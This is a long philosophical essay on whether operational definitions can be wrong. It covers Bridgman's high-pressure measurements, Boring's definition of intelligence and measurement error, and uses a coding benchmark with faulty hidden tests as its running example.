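# Can an operational definition be wrong? Measurement error, better instruments and corrected benchmarks

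## What does it mean to define a concept by the procedure that measures it?

An operational definition identifies a concept with the procedure that measures it. Under such a definition, length is whatever one gets by laying a measuring rod along an object and counting, and temperature is whatever a specified thermometer shows. Operationalism is the view that scientific concepts mean no more than their measuring procedures. The American physicist Percy Bridgman gave the view its best-known statement in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), and psychologists took it up in the 1930s. Most philosophers had turned against it by the middle of the century, partly because a procedure that defines its own concept seems unable to give a wrong result. The same difficulty arises in artificial intelligence, where researchers compare systems by their scores on fixed tests and sometimes treat the score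 as the ability itself.

Researchers call such a test a benchmark. It has a set of tasks, or items, and a rule for scoring them. In a quiz, the rule compares each response with an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. Coding benchmarks need a different rule because many programs can solve the same problem. In a typical item, the model receives a piece of existing software and a description of a fault in it, and writes a repair. The people running the benchmark then use hidden tests, short programs that the model never sees, to check whether the repaired software behaves as it should. The item counts as solved if every hidden test passes, and the score is the share of items solved.

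Suppose a model solves 130 of the 200 items on a coding benchmark, for a score of 65%. A programmer checks the 70 failures and finds that the model's code works in ten of them. In one, the hidden tests required an error message with exact wording that the task description never mentioned. She says the score should have been 70%, and most people would agree. But if her colleagues define coding ability as the score on this benchmark, then the model's coding ability was 65%, and the score could not have been wrong. She can write new hidden tests and get 70%, but strictly speaking she will have measured a different ability. What, then, does she mean when she says the first score was wrong?

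### Bridgman's gauges

Bridgman studied matter under very high pressure at Harvard. According to Lindh's (1946) *Award ceremony speech* for Bridgman's Nobel Prize, the practical limit before him was about 3,000 kilograms per square centimetre, roughly 3,000 times atmospheric pressure. Bridgman invented a seal that gripped tighter as the pressure rose, and with it he eventually made research possible at up to 100,000 kilograms per square centimetre.

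Bridgman therefore needed a way to measure the pressure he had reached. The most direct instrument was the free-piston gauge, which gives pressure as the force on a piston divided by its area, *p* = *F*/*A*, after corrections for deformation of the metal parts. For everyday use he preferred a coil of manganin, an alloy whose electrical resistance rises with pressure, because he could seal it inside the apparatus. Lisell had earlier found that the resistance rises in proportion to pressure up to 4,200 atmospheres. According to Kemble and Birch (1970), in *Percy Williams Bridgman*, Bridgman built an improved piston gauge in 1911, compared the coil with it, and found that the resistance stayed proportional to pressure up to at least 12,000. He also used the piston gauge to measure the pressure at which mercury melts at 0°C, which he put at 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre. He could then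 calibrate a coil by compressing mercury at 0°C until it changed state and marking that point as 7,640.

When Bridgman recorded a pressure of 10,000, he got the number through a chain that ran from a coil to a mercury sample to a piston, all in his own basement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) says this predicament helps to explain why he thought so hard about concepts that have no method of measurement. But his philosophy probably started elsewhere. Kemble and Birch trace it to 1914, when a colleague's death left Bridgman with two electrodynamics courses to teach at short notice and he found the subject's basic ideas distressingly obscure. They suspect, though, that his word "operational" owed a good deal to his daily work with pumps, bridges and notebooks.

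The other influence was Einstein. Physicists had assumed that whether two events happen at the same time does not depend on the observer. Einstein asked how an observer would determine this for events far apart, and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought that physicists should have seen this possibility without waiting for the experiments, and that they had missed it because they defined concepts by supposed properties. Newton, for example, described an absolute time that flows evenly without regard to anything external. No procedure measures such a time, so Bridgman concluded that the phrase "absolute time" has no meaning, which is a stronger claim than saying that absolute time does not exist.

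Bridgman's remedy was to define a concept by its procedure. He wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", by which he meant a specified way of measuring or testing. The operations are physical for a physical concept such as length and mental for a mathematical concept such as continuity, where they are the steps for working out whether a given collection of magnitudes is continuous. Bridgman thought that physicists who kept to this rule would never have to give up a concept on finding that nothing in nature matched it.

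### One word, several lengths

Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house lot, one lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts how many times it fits. One also has to correct for things like the rod's temperature or, in a vertical measurement, its distortion under its own weight. He counted all these precautions as part of the procedure, and he accepted that better experiments might some day add to the list.

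To measure a large tract of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, then sights a distant point from each end of it through a theodolite, an instrument for measuring angles. If the base line has length *b* and the two angles are α and β, the distance from the first end to the point is *b* sin β / sin(α + β). She never lays a rod along that distance. The long sides of the triangle are beams of light, and the formula holds only if light travels in straight lines and space obeys Euclid's geometry. Gauss once checked that the angles of a large triangle on the ground add up to two right angles, and they did, within experimental error, but nobody had checked the long sides with a metre stick. To find the distance to the moon, one can time a light signal there and back and multiply half that time by the speed of light, a method even further removed from measuring with a rod. Bridgman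 held that length by touch and length by light are strictly two concepts and ought to have two names. Physicists keep one name because nobody has detected a difference between the numbers where both procedures apply.

For moving bodies, different procedures for measuring length can give different results. A passenger who boards a ten-metre streetcar with a metre stick gets ten metres at any speed, as far as anyone can tell. In Einstein's procedure, two observers on the ground with synchronised clocks note where the two ends of the car are at the same instant, then measure the distance between those places with a rod. This gives ten metres multiplied by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the speed of the car and *c* the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the result is about 8.7 metres. Bridgman saw no conflict between the two figures, because to him they were measurements of two different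 things that happen to be equal when the car stands still.

Bridgman therefore asked that any new procedure give the same numbers as the old one wherever both apply, and warned that the two might still diverge elsewhere. This happened in his own later work. In the 1940s he recorded how metals change volume under pressure, and around 1950 how their electrical resistance changes, using a different apparatus for each. Jeffery, Barnett and colleagues (1966), in *Pressure Calibration to 100 kbar Based on the Compression of NaCl*, report that he had forced the two pressure scales to agree below 30 kilobars (a kilobar is about a thousand atmospheres). Above that, barium changed abruptly at 59 kilobars on the volume scale and at 78 on the resistance scale. Other physicists then measured volume and resistance on the same piece of barium at once and found that it was a single change. The field kept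 the volume scale, with small corrections, and attributed the resistance figure to the unknown spread of pressure inside the apparatus. Jeffery and colleagues calculated the pressure from the compression of salt crystals packed around the metal, and got 53.3 kilobars. A strict reader of the 1927 book could have accepted both of Bridgman's figures as measurements of two different quantities that share the name "pressure".

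Bridgman later loosened this view. In 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that his statement about concepts and operations being synonymous was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". In the same article he tied the meaning of a term more loosely to the conditions under which he would use it. He came to dislike the word "operationalism" because he thought it implied a dogma. Koch, in *Bridgman's "operational analysis" versus "operational definition" in psychology*, accuses psychologists of basing their reading of him on little more than one slogan taken out of its paragraph. But that slogan creates the problem for the programmer and her ten items. If the benchmark is instead one good way among others of finding out about coding ability, her complaint is ordinary.

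### Boring's sentence

Psychology had its own slogan four years before Bridgman's book. During the First World War the American army gave its recruits intelligence tests, and the results set off a public quarrel, much of it over the finding that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. The journalist Walter Lippmann warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), published in *The New Republic*, that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule. In the same magazine, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "Intelligence is what the tests test."

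Boring meant his definition of intelligence as a starting point, though it can sound like a dismissal of the whole subject or a boast. He observed that people who repeat a test get nearly the same score as before, and that a different test ranks them in roughly the same order, so there is something stable to study. He called his definition narrow but "the only point of departure for a rigorous discussion of the tests", and he expected later observation to extend it. He regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word, since "intelligence" ordinarily means much more than doing well on such tests.

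Boring used his definition to answer critics who said that timed tests are unfair to people who work slowly and accurately. He replied that tested intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so a slow worker has less of it. He mentioned army surgeons who were good at their jobs but scored low. In his view, the tests had not misjudged them. Their surgical knowledge and skill were special abilities, not intelligence in his sense, and their low scores implied only that they had acquired their skill relatively late. By the same reasoning, the 65% score of the programmer's model and its ability to write working code are two separate facts about it.

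Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, a history of operationism in psychology, warns against reading Boring as if he had anticipated Bridgman. Their texts show one clear difference. Bridgman held that two procedures define two concepts until someone shows a reason to join them. Boring took the agreement between different tests as a sign that they all measure a "common factor", each along with some special ability of its own, which is already a claim about something behind any single test.

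### How a score turns into a definition

A benchmark score comes to define an ability through use, and the people who publish the benchmark seldom announce the definition. A buyer choosing between two models cannot inspect what the models can do, but anyone with access to the models and the test items can check their scores. The column in the results table is headed "coding", and before long the claim that one model codes better than another rests on that column alone. Bridgman held that the true meaning of a term is found in what people do with it, not in what they say about it. By that rule, a team has defined coding ability operationally if it settles every dispute about it by looking up the score, whatever its documentation says, but not if it would overrule the score after watching the model fail at real work.

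Psychologists have long blurred the difference between defining a concept by a measurement and treating the measurement as a sign of it. In the methods courses that Green describes, a student who wants to study anger chooses something measurable, such as loudness of voice or blood pressure, and calls it the operational definition of anger. Yet most psychologists believe that anger is a real state which these measurements indicate only indirectly. Green objects that this usage has little to do with what operational definitions meant in the 1920s. Most people who quote benchmark scores probably also present the score as the definition of an ability while believing that it is only an indirect sign of it.

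### Error and validity

Random error is the scatter among repeated measurements, and averaging reduces it. Language models' output usually involves some chance, so the same model may score 63, 66, 65, 67 and 64% in five runs of the same benchmark. The average is 65%. If the runs are independent, the scatter of such an average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs.

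Systematic error is a deviation that repeats with each measurement, so averaging does not remove it. Bridgman used the 1911 figure of 7,640 for the mercury point as his standard in later calibrations, so any error in it affected every compressibility he measured with a manganin gauge. Kemble and Birch report that in 1963 Newhall, Abbott and Dunn, with far more elaborate equipment, got 7,715.6, about 1% higher. Since the coil's resistance rises in proportion to pressure, what Bridgman recorded as 10,000 becomes roughly 10,100 on the newer value. Repeating his measurement would not have revealed the difference. Similarly, the hidden tests for the ten faulty items in the coding benchmark will reject working code however often one reruns them.

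A test is valid if it measures what it is said to measure, though accounts of validity differ. If all 200 items in the coding benchmark concern a single programming language, "coding ability" may be the wrong name for what the benchmark measures, even if the scores are steady and every hidden test is fair.

The programmer can find random error from the scores alone, because scatter is how far they differ from one another. To assess systematic error and validity, she needs something besides the scores. She has that for her ten items, because she read the code and saw that it worked. If her colleagues mean their definition strictly, they have to explain why what she saw should count.

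## If the procedure defines the concept, can it ever give a wrong result?

The programmer's colleagues can answer that whatever she saw in the ten programs, it was not coding ability as they define it. Their answer is a case of a general argument about any concept that people define by a procedure:

1. The concept means only what the procedure yields. Its value for a given thing is the result one gets by carrying out the procedure correctly on that thing.
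2. A result is in error only if it differs from the concept's value.
3. Therefore a correctly executed procedure never gives a result that is in error.

Metrologists, the specialists in measurement, would recognise premise 2. The entry *measurement error* in JCGM's international vocabulary defines error as the measured value minus a reference value. If *P*(*x*) is what the procedure yields when applied to *x*, and *C*(*x*) is the value of the concept for *x*, the error is *P*(*x*) − *C*(*x*). Premise 1 makes *C*(*x*) the same number as *P*(*x*), so the error is zero for every *x*, whatever anyone later observes.

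Bridgman wanted definitions that experience could not overturn. His critics object that, with such definitions, nobody could ever discover that the procedure measures badly.

### Three more things the definition rules out

If premise 1 is true, nobody can sensibly ask whether the procedure is valid. Suppose a psychologist defines anger as loudness of voice and means nothing more by the word. Then a man shouting over a lawnmower is angry, a woman in a silent fury is not, and it makes no sense to say the sound meter got either of them wrong. The philosopher Donald Gillies pressed this objection in 1972. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a method that defines its own concept is automatically valid, by convention or even as a tautology, and validity is an interesting question only if the concept has some meaning beyond the method. Bickhard, in *The Tragedy of Operationalism*,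 also calls it pointless to ask about validity when the procedure defines the concept.

*Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) gives a short list of the problems that turned most writers away from operationalism, starting with the "automatic reliability" it gave to measuring operations. "Reliability" has to mean trustworthiness here, since defining a concept by a procedure doesn't stop repeated measurements from giving different results.

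If the procedure defines the concept, there also can't be a better procedure for the same concept. Green gives the example of a digital watch, which most people would say measures time better than a spring-driven one. If time is whatever the spring watch shows, the digital watch either measures some other quantity or is meant to match the spring watch and is wrong whenever the two differ. Either way, it can't be better at measuring time. Green observes that even Bridgman distinguished better operations from worse ones, which seems to require an idea of what they are better at measuring.

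If the procedure defines the concept, any change to the procedure produces a new concept. Bridgman accepted this, writing that "in changing the operations we have really changed the concept". So does Wilson's *A Note on Operationism*, which defends the view that scientists can define all their terms by observations. Suppose physicists first define temperature by a mercury thermometer, then add a platinum resistance thermometer for places where mercury doesn't work. Wilson says that, as far as logic goes, they now have a different concept. They keep the old word because the instruments agree wherever both work, and because the formula that links an object's density to its temperature has the same form with either instrument.

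### Measuring the same thing twice

L. J. Russell, who reviewed Bridgman's book in 1928, thought that if a ruler and a theodolite give two concepts of length, then so do two rulers, two people using one ruler, or one person using it on two occasions. Disagreement between any two of these results should not worry anyone, and agreement would mean no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape around his chest both reading 37.

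In *Operationism again*, a reply to a psychologist who had defended Bridgman, Green calls Russell's criticism decisive. He argues that people can measure one concept repeatedly only if the concept is somehow "apart from" the operations, so that the person with the ruler records a length rather than creating it. He admits that philosophers still disagree about what "apart from" means. But he thinks that psychologists who recommend several measures of one attribute because the results converge should explain what the results converge on.

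An operationalist can fairly answer part of this. A procedure is a type of action, like a recipe, that two people can both follow. Bridgman allowed a physicist to leave out of the description any variation that experience had shown not to affect the result. So if two rulers always agree, an operationalist can treat measuring with either one as the same procedure, without mentioning a length apart from the rulers.

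The reply is weaker when repeated runs give different results. The five runs of the benchmark that averaged 65% were all carried out correctly, so by premise 1 the model has five coding abilities at once. The natural fix is to define coding ability as the average of five runs. A single run can then be wrong, as the one that gave 63% is by two points. But five more runs would probably have a slightly different average, so the same problem arises on a smaller scale. Test theorists appeal to an average over endless repetitions, which nobody can carry out. So Green seems to assess the difficulty correctly, although a fuller description of the procedure removes more of it than he allows.

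### What can still go wrong

The argument applies only when the procedure is carried out correctly. If someone accidentally scores the model against last year's answer key, even the strictest operationalist can call the result wrong, because it did not come from the defining procedure. The JCGM entry calls such cases mistakes and distinguishes them from measurement error.

Analytical chemists routinely use operational definitions. A laboratory may shake a soil sample with a specified acid for a specified time and report the cadmium that dissolves as "extractable cadmium". A stronger acid would dissolve more, but that does not make the first figure too low, because extractable cadmium is defined here as the amount this method extracts. Eurachem's *Treatment of an observed bias*, a 2017 leaflet for testing laboratories, states that where the method defines the quantity, the method's bias is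 zero by definition, but the laboratory may still have a bias of its own. If its acid is weaker than the method requires, it will find too little cadmium every time, and it can detect this by comparing its results with those of other laboratories using the same method.

So a result can be systematically wrong even under an operational definition, as long as the error comes from one laboratory's way of working. The equivalent for a benchmark would be a research group whose software cuts off the model's answers too early. The programmer's faulty hidden tests differ because every group that runs the benchmark as instructed will reject the same working code. Under the chemists' rule, that error is method bias and counts as zero.

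An operational definition can also be useless. Defining a model's coding ability as the number of letters in its name would give a procedure that is easy, repeatable and never in error. Nobody would adopt it, because it would predict nothing about the model's code. Wilson holds that the reasons for choosing a definition never come from logic, and that scientists want concepts that appear in laws. An operationalist can therefore criticise a procedure quite severely, but cannot say that it gave a false value for the concept it defines.

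### What counts as carrying it out correctly?

The simplest answer is that one follows the written instructions, but these are never complete. Bridgman's list of precautions for the measuring rod was open-ended, and in principle included the rod's path and speed as it moved from each position to the next.

Suppose the instructions for measuring length with a steel rod did not mention temperature. A surveyor measures a 100-metre plot on a freezing morning and again on a summer afternoon 40 degrees warmer. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree, so the warm rod is longer, fits fewer times, and gives a result nearly five centimetres shorter. Both measurements followed the instructions, so if the instructions define length, the plot shrank.

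Any surveyor would say that the rod had changed and the ground had not, and she would add temperature to her list of precautions. The operationalist can say instead that she replaced one concept of length with another that gives steadier results, and that the summer figure was a correct value of the old one. This is consistent, but few surveyors think of their precautions that way.

Whether the argument works therefore depends on what "correctly" means. If it means "according to the current list", the argument works, and a distortion that nobody has yet put on the list can never make a result wrong. If it means "with every source of distortion controlled", then a result can be distorted, so there must be something that it misrepresents, and premise 1 is false.

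Bridgman never settled what an operation is, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added "paper-and-pencil" operations to the physical and mental ones, and he admitted in 1953 that he had not really analysed what makes an operation suitable. Henry Margenau, a physicist at Yale, objected that the view is trivial if symbolic and mental operations count, and too restrictive if only laboratory procedures do. On the wider version, the programmer could argue that when she read ten programs and judged that they worked, she was performing an operation too. Her colleagues would then have to explain why their operation defines coding ability and hers does not.

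### Five wrong keys

Take a test of 100 questions whose answer key is wrong on five. A model gives the right answer to each question with probability 0.95. On the five bad questions it gives the wrongly keyed answer, and so earns the point, with probability 0.01. Its expected score is

95 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.01 = 90.3.

With the key repaired, the expected score is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The 4.7-point gap is the number of bad questions times the difference between the two probabilities, 5 × (0.95 − 0.01). If the answers are independent, the score on a single run will vary around its expected value by about two points, but averaging many runs would not shrink the gap.

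Most people would say that the old key understated the model's ability. A strict operationalist has to say that there are two tests, which measure two different abilities, and that the model scores 90.3 on one and 95 on the other. On this view, neither score corrects the other, just as neither of Bridgman's two lengths for a moving streetcar corrects the other.

Someone who defines an ability by a test can still accept that the test contains errors. If the answer key gives 54 as the product of 7 and 8, he can agree that the entry is false, because arithmetic settles that and the test does not. He can also recommend the repaired test because it better predicts how models do on other work. But he cannot infer from the false entry that the original score was false. The score correctly reported how often the model matched the key, and on his definition the ability consists in matching the key,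 including its wrong answers.

The repair can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model gives the right answer with probability 0.93 on the 95 good questions, but shares the key-writer's misconceptions and gives the keyed answer on all five bad ones. Its expected score is 93.35 on the old key, ahead of the first model's 90.3. On the repaired key it falls to 88.35, against 95 for the first model. A strict operationalist would say that the two keys define different abilities and the models rank differently on each. On this view, a buyer who chose the second model on the old scores did not get false information about "knowledge" as the old test defined it, and the operationalist would have to explain to the buyer what, if anything, was wrong.

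Wilson's explanation of why the word survives a change of procedure does not help here, because it requires the old and new procedures to give the same results wherever both apply. The old and repaired keys give different results for the same model on the same questions.

The operationalist can instead specify the procedure as "give a point for each right answer". The five bad entries are then mistakes in carrying out the procedure, and the defined value was 95 all along. But on this definition, following the published key exactly gives the wrong result, because the ability is defined by the right answers and a real key can contain wrong ones.

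He can also ask what procedure produced the example's starting figure, the 0.95 probability that the model gives the right answer. If it came from marking the model's answers against a correct key, then the example has compared one procedure with another, as he said. The arithmetic shows how strange it is to treat the two scores as equally correct, but it does not by itself refute someone who is willing to do so.

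### The referee's decision

Some stipulations of this kind are harmless. Suppose a referee awards a goal, a replay shows that the ball never crossed the line, and the league still records the match as 2–1. The official result is whatever the referee reports, subject to any appeal the league allows, so there is no other official result that he could have missed.

But supporters can still say that he got it wrong, because the rules of football state what a goal is and he was trying to apply them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart contrasted law with an imaginary game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so nobody could accuse the scorer of a bad decision. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart accepted that judges have some discretion but denied that it turns a court into that game.

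Like "official result", "score on the first version of the test" is a convenient label that cannot mislead anyone who uses it only in that sense. Calling the score "coding ability" can mislead people if they then draw the usual conclusions from that name, for example that a model with a higher score will write better software. The definition does not justify that conclusion, which may turn out to be false.

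### Three readings of the first premise

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 2 is hard to reject. A critic could take the reference value from a different procedure, such as careful review of the code by hand, and call the difference an error, but the operationalist will answer that this compares two different concepts. The main dispute is over premise 1, and people who say that a procedure "defines" a concept have meant at least three things by it.

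**The procedure gives the whole meaning.** Bridgman took this view in 1927 when he wrote that a concept means "nothing more than" a set of operations, and everything above follows from it. It is also the least plausible reading. When someone says that a plot is 40 metres long, she means partly that 40 metres of fence will reach from end to end, and she may be wrong about that. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who distrusted unobservable entities, wrote in *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* (B. F. Skinner Foundation) that Bridgman's claim of synonymy "cannot be taken literally". In another passage reproduced by the Foundation, he also criticises looser versions, complaining that defining a concept "in terms of" operations, or basing propositions "upon" them, may outline a programme but leaves the relation between concept and operation unstated.

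**The procedure fixes what the word refers to.** Pointing at a man picks him out without saying everything that is true of him. Similarly, people might use a procedure to pick out a quantity, as they once used a metal bar to fix the metre, and then keep talking about that quantity where the procedure is unavailable or goes wrong. The procedure would then be immune from error at most in the cases that fixed the reference. This reading assumes there is a single quantity to pick out, which is easier to believe of length than of coding ability.

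**The procedure is evidence for the concept.** On this reading, premise 1 is false. The philosopher Mario Bunge thought "operational definition" was a misnomer and proposed "indicator hypotheses", which connect something unobservable with something observable. Uljana Feest argues that the psychologists of the 1930s were already doing something like this. In her account, reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they were stating, partially and provisionally, which observations they took as signs of what they were studying.

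In Bickhard's example, a psychologist suspects that one mental task requires an extra processing step that another doesn't. She predicts that people will take longer on it, and perhaps make more mistakes, and she measures both. The stopwatch doesn't define the extra step. Even with a faultless stopwatch, she could be wrong about the step, because the delay might have another cause.

If the programmer's colleagues mean only this, they have an ordinary disagreement with her about evidence. The score is one sign of how well the model codes, and the ten programs she read and found to work are another. She may have misread one of the programs, and her colleagues can check.

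## How do defenders of operational definitions account for better measurement?

If the score is only evidence of coding ability, the programmer can correct it, but her colleagues have then given up the strict form of their definition. Most defenders of operational definitions would rather not give up that much. They accept that scientists correct their instruments and replace them with better ones, and they explain in several ways what "better" means.

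### Writing the corrections into the procedure

Bridgman counted correcting for the measuring rod's temperature as part of measuring a length, along with checking that the rod is not a magnet and that no electrical forces act on it. So the number of times the rod fits along the ground is only an indication, and the length is the corrected result. A surveyor who forgets to correct for temperature has not finished the procedure, so her mistake does not show that the procedure itself can be wrong.

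This accounts for much of what people ordinarily call error, such as a misread number, or a worn tape if the instructions tell the surveyor to compare it with a standard. The programmer's colleagues could give the same account. Some benchmark builders already require that the model has not seen the items, and her colleagues could also require a second person to check each hidden test against the task description before it counts. The 65% would then result from carrying out the procedure carelessly.

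Defenders of operational definitions still need a way to find out which rules to add. Bridgman relied on experience. A physicist can discover a missing precaution by varying one circumstance at a time and checking whether the measurement changes, without knowing the true length.

That method finds only things that vary. Machinists build up exact lengths by stacking polished steel blocks of known thickness, called Johansson gauges. Bridgman notes that the blocks have to be clean so that they touch. At smaller dimensions the physicist has to worry about films of moisture on the steel, then films of gas, until he has to work in a vacuum. Moisture changes with the weather, so he could notice it from the scatter in his results. But suppose every block in every laboratory carried a film of gas of the same thickness. The stack would always be slightly thicker than the steel alone, but the film would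 cause no scatter. If someone then found the film by another method, physicists would want to say that the earlier figures had been too large for the steel, but a strict operationalist could say only that they now use a different procedure.

The programmer's faulty hidden tests are like the film of gas, because nothing in the scores prompts anyone to add a rule.

### Agreement where both procedures work

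Bridgman would keep a word after a change of procedure if the old and new procedures agree wherever both apply. This condition also provides a sense in which the new procedure can be better. Suppose an old thermometer, marked in whole degrees, gives 19, 21, 20, 20 and 20 in the same bath, and a new one gives 20.1, 20.0, 20.1, 20.1 and 20.0. The new readings fall within the scatter of the old ones and vary much less. If the new thermometer also works at temperatures where the old one bursts, it is better in two respects, and neither depends on the idea of a true temperature.

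Green's example of the watches is less persuasive here, because an operationalist can prefer digital watches on the grounds that they keep agreeing with each other. Two digital watches that agree in the morning will still agree in the evening, while two spring-driven ones may be half a minute apart. Steadiness alone would not be enough, since a stopped watch is perfectly steady but agrees with the others only twice a day.

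This account cannot explain an improvement that changes the old numbers by more than their scatter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that scientists often have to modify their initial operational criteria as their theories develop. He thought that a science that gave every procedure its own concept would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature. Agreement between Bridgman's two pressure scales at lower pressures also gave nobody a reason to prefer one scale's figure for barium over the other's.

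In psychology, two procedures seldom agree closely enough to be treated as measuring one concept. Psychiatrists measure depression with the Hamilton scale or the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, which gives less weight to bodily symptoms. Researchers can work out which totals on the two scales correspond on average, which helps them compare groups of patients. But a patient whose remaining complaints are mostly bodily could count as depressed on the Hamilton scale and recovered on the other. By Bridgman's rule the scales define two concepts of depression, so moving from one to the other can't be an improvement in measuring a single concept.

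### Definitions for the time being

On Feest's reading, the psychologists of the 1930s never meant their definitions to be final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Edward Tolman, who had to control how hungry rats were to study how they solve problems. He defined hunger operationally as the time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed a quantity he could set. On this reading, if a sick rat refused food after a day without any, Tolman could still say it wasn't hungry.

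Feest's own example is implicit memory, as she explained to Sutton (2025) in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*. In a typical priming test, people read a list of words and later complete fragments of words. They do better with words from the list, even if they don't remember seeing them. Psychologists found that people who did badly on ordinary memory tests could do well on priming tests, so they posited a separate kind of memory. At first they knew little about it except that priming tests reveal it. Feest (2010), in *Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, proposes treating such concepts as research tools. Psychologists start with the priming test, learn more about implicit memory by using it, and may then design other tests. She told Sutton that criticising and replacing a method may well be a sign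 of progress.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists in the 1950s made it a policy to use several procedures for one concept and to treat none of them as its full meaning. They called this "multiple" or "convergent" operationism.

Feest's reading explains every kind of improvement, including the repair of a wrong answer key, because it allows that a test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. But the psychologists she describes no longer claim that a concept means nothing more than the procedure used to measure it, so her reading defends their practice without answering the argument against strict operationalism.

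Some philosophers of psychology defend a more cautious version that keeps the strict definition temporarily. Suppose a psychologist has assembled some memory tasks and puzzles, and doesn't know whether success on them comes from a single skill, several skills or practice at taking tests. For now, she defines intelligence as what her tests test, because anything richer would be a guess. She can accept that something produces the results without saying what it is. Meanwhile, she can study how much the results scatter, but she can't ask whether they are accurate.

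A defender of operational definitions can ask whether a test measures well once she says what the test tracks. If she says a well-being questionnaire tracks how people judge their lives as a whole, she can have them think aloud while they answer, and she may find that many think only about the past week. But she is then no longer using the questionnaire as the definition of well-being.

The preprint *Re-assessing the role of operational definitions in psychology* makes a more direct challenge, arguing that many current models measure better because they drop the assumption of a fixed procedure. Adaptive tests, for example, don't use a fixed list of questions. A computer chooses each question based on the previous answers, so two people may not share a single item. An operationalist can reply that the computer's rule for choosing questions is now the procedure. But the designers must have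 had some reason to think that different questions could measure the same ability in different people, and a definition that ties the ability to particular questions can't provide that reason.

### Judging a concept by its use

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on operationalism, Hasok Chang suggests that Bridgman was doing what philosophers now call conceptual engineering, the deliberate design of concepts for a purpose. In 1950, Rudolf Carnap proposed that a new concept should be exact, simple and reasonably similar to the old one, and above all that it should help scientists formulate general laws.

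Bridgman illustrated this kind of choice with a driver who measures his speed by counting the milestones he passes and timing them with his dashboard clock. According to relativity, people on the roadside find that his clock runs slow, so if they measure his speed as *v*, he gets *v* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At half the speed of light this is 0.58*c*, and at 99% of it about 7*c*. Bridgman liked that this definition would set no limit on the speed a body could reach with enough energy, but it would also give light an infinite speed, which he thought most unnatural. He concluded that physicists could not treat all phenomena simply at the same time. Neither speed is a mistaken value of the other, and physicists can still have good reasons to prefer one.

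On this account, a new procedure can be better even if it contradicts the old one. Physicists had a reason to abandon one of Bridgman's pressure scales. A single change in barium should not happen at two different pressures, and a scale on which it does leads to worse laws.

Critics worry that anything goes if scientists may design their concepts, but I think scientists would still face real constraints. A researcher who expected richer people to report more well-being could try rewriting the questionnaire until they did. But if she moved too far from the everyday meaning of well-being, her colleagues would say that she had changed the subject. She also couldn't decide how answers to the new questions would vary with illness or divorce.

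However, an incorrect measure can be more useful than a correct one. Suppose a history quiz has five wrong entries in its key, all from a popular textbook. Pupils who studied the textbook get those points, and their teachers mark essays by the same book. The uncorrected key may therefore predict the pupils' grades better than a corrected one would, which would make it the better key if the purpose is to predict grades.

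A defender can answer with Carnap's requirement of similarity. The quiz is supposed to measure knowledge of history, and in the ordinary sense of the word, nobody can know a falsehood. That is a good answer, but it relies on a meaning of "knowledge" that does not come from the quiz.

### Heating, melting and other things people do

Chang adds that not every procedure is a measurement. People can melt iron without knowing precisely at what temperature it melts. They also know that a fire heats whatever is over it, that more fuel produces more heat, and that a hot object and a cold one in contact approach the same temperature. All of this is part of what they mean by temperature, so they can use it to check a thermometer.

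Suppose someone mixes equal amounts of hot and cold water. If the thermometer reads 60 degrees for the hot water and 20 for the cold, it should read something between the two for the mixture. If it reads 75, there is a fault somewhere, and we can tell this without a better thermometer. The nineteenth-century chemist John Frederic Daniell reasoned in this way against some of the potter Josiah Wedgwood's figures for very high temperatures, pointing out that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat.

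Bridgman's book describes a similar check on length. Physicists had used X-rays to find that the planes of atoms in a certain crystal were about 3 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres apart. Ideally, this would mean that 33 million planes stack to a centimetre, but nobody can count them, and the figure came from an equation in the wave theory of light. However, physicists could use the spacing and the crystal's density to calculate how much each atom weighs. They could then use those weights, with the spacings in other crystals containing the same atoms, to predict those crystals' densities. Bridgman reports that such checks had all succeeded and had greatly restored his confidence in the figure.

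He even said, in the same book, that having several physically distinct procedures for a concept is "what we mean by the reality of things not given directly by experience". He applied this to quantities that physicists infer, such as the stress inside a solid body. This view fits badly with his slogan that a concept is synonymous with one set of operations, but it better describes how physicists work.

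Checks of this kind catch large errors more easily than small ones. Mixing water by hand, for example, won't show that a thermometer is off by a tenth of a degree. Such checks are still enough for the programmer's case. People run programs, build on them and notice when they break, all without scoring a benchmark. If these activities are part of what "coding ability" means, then her ten working programs are evidence against the score. Her colleagues can accept this and still define abilities by what people do, as the later Bridgman did, but they can't also say that the ability is nothing more than the score.

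### Nothing behind the total

In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), the psychologists van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom argued that Boring's sentence may be right, for a reason that has little to do with the meaning of words.

People who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others. The usual explanation is a common cause, which psychologists call *g*. It is a latent variable, an unobserved attribute that a statistical model uses to explain the answers. If *g* exists, a test can measure it well or badly. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed an alternative, the mutualism model, in which abilities help each other develop. For example, a child with a good memory may learn words faster, and a larger vocabulary may make new things easier to remember.

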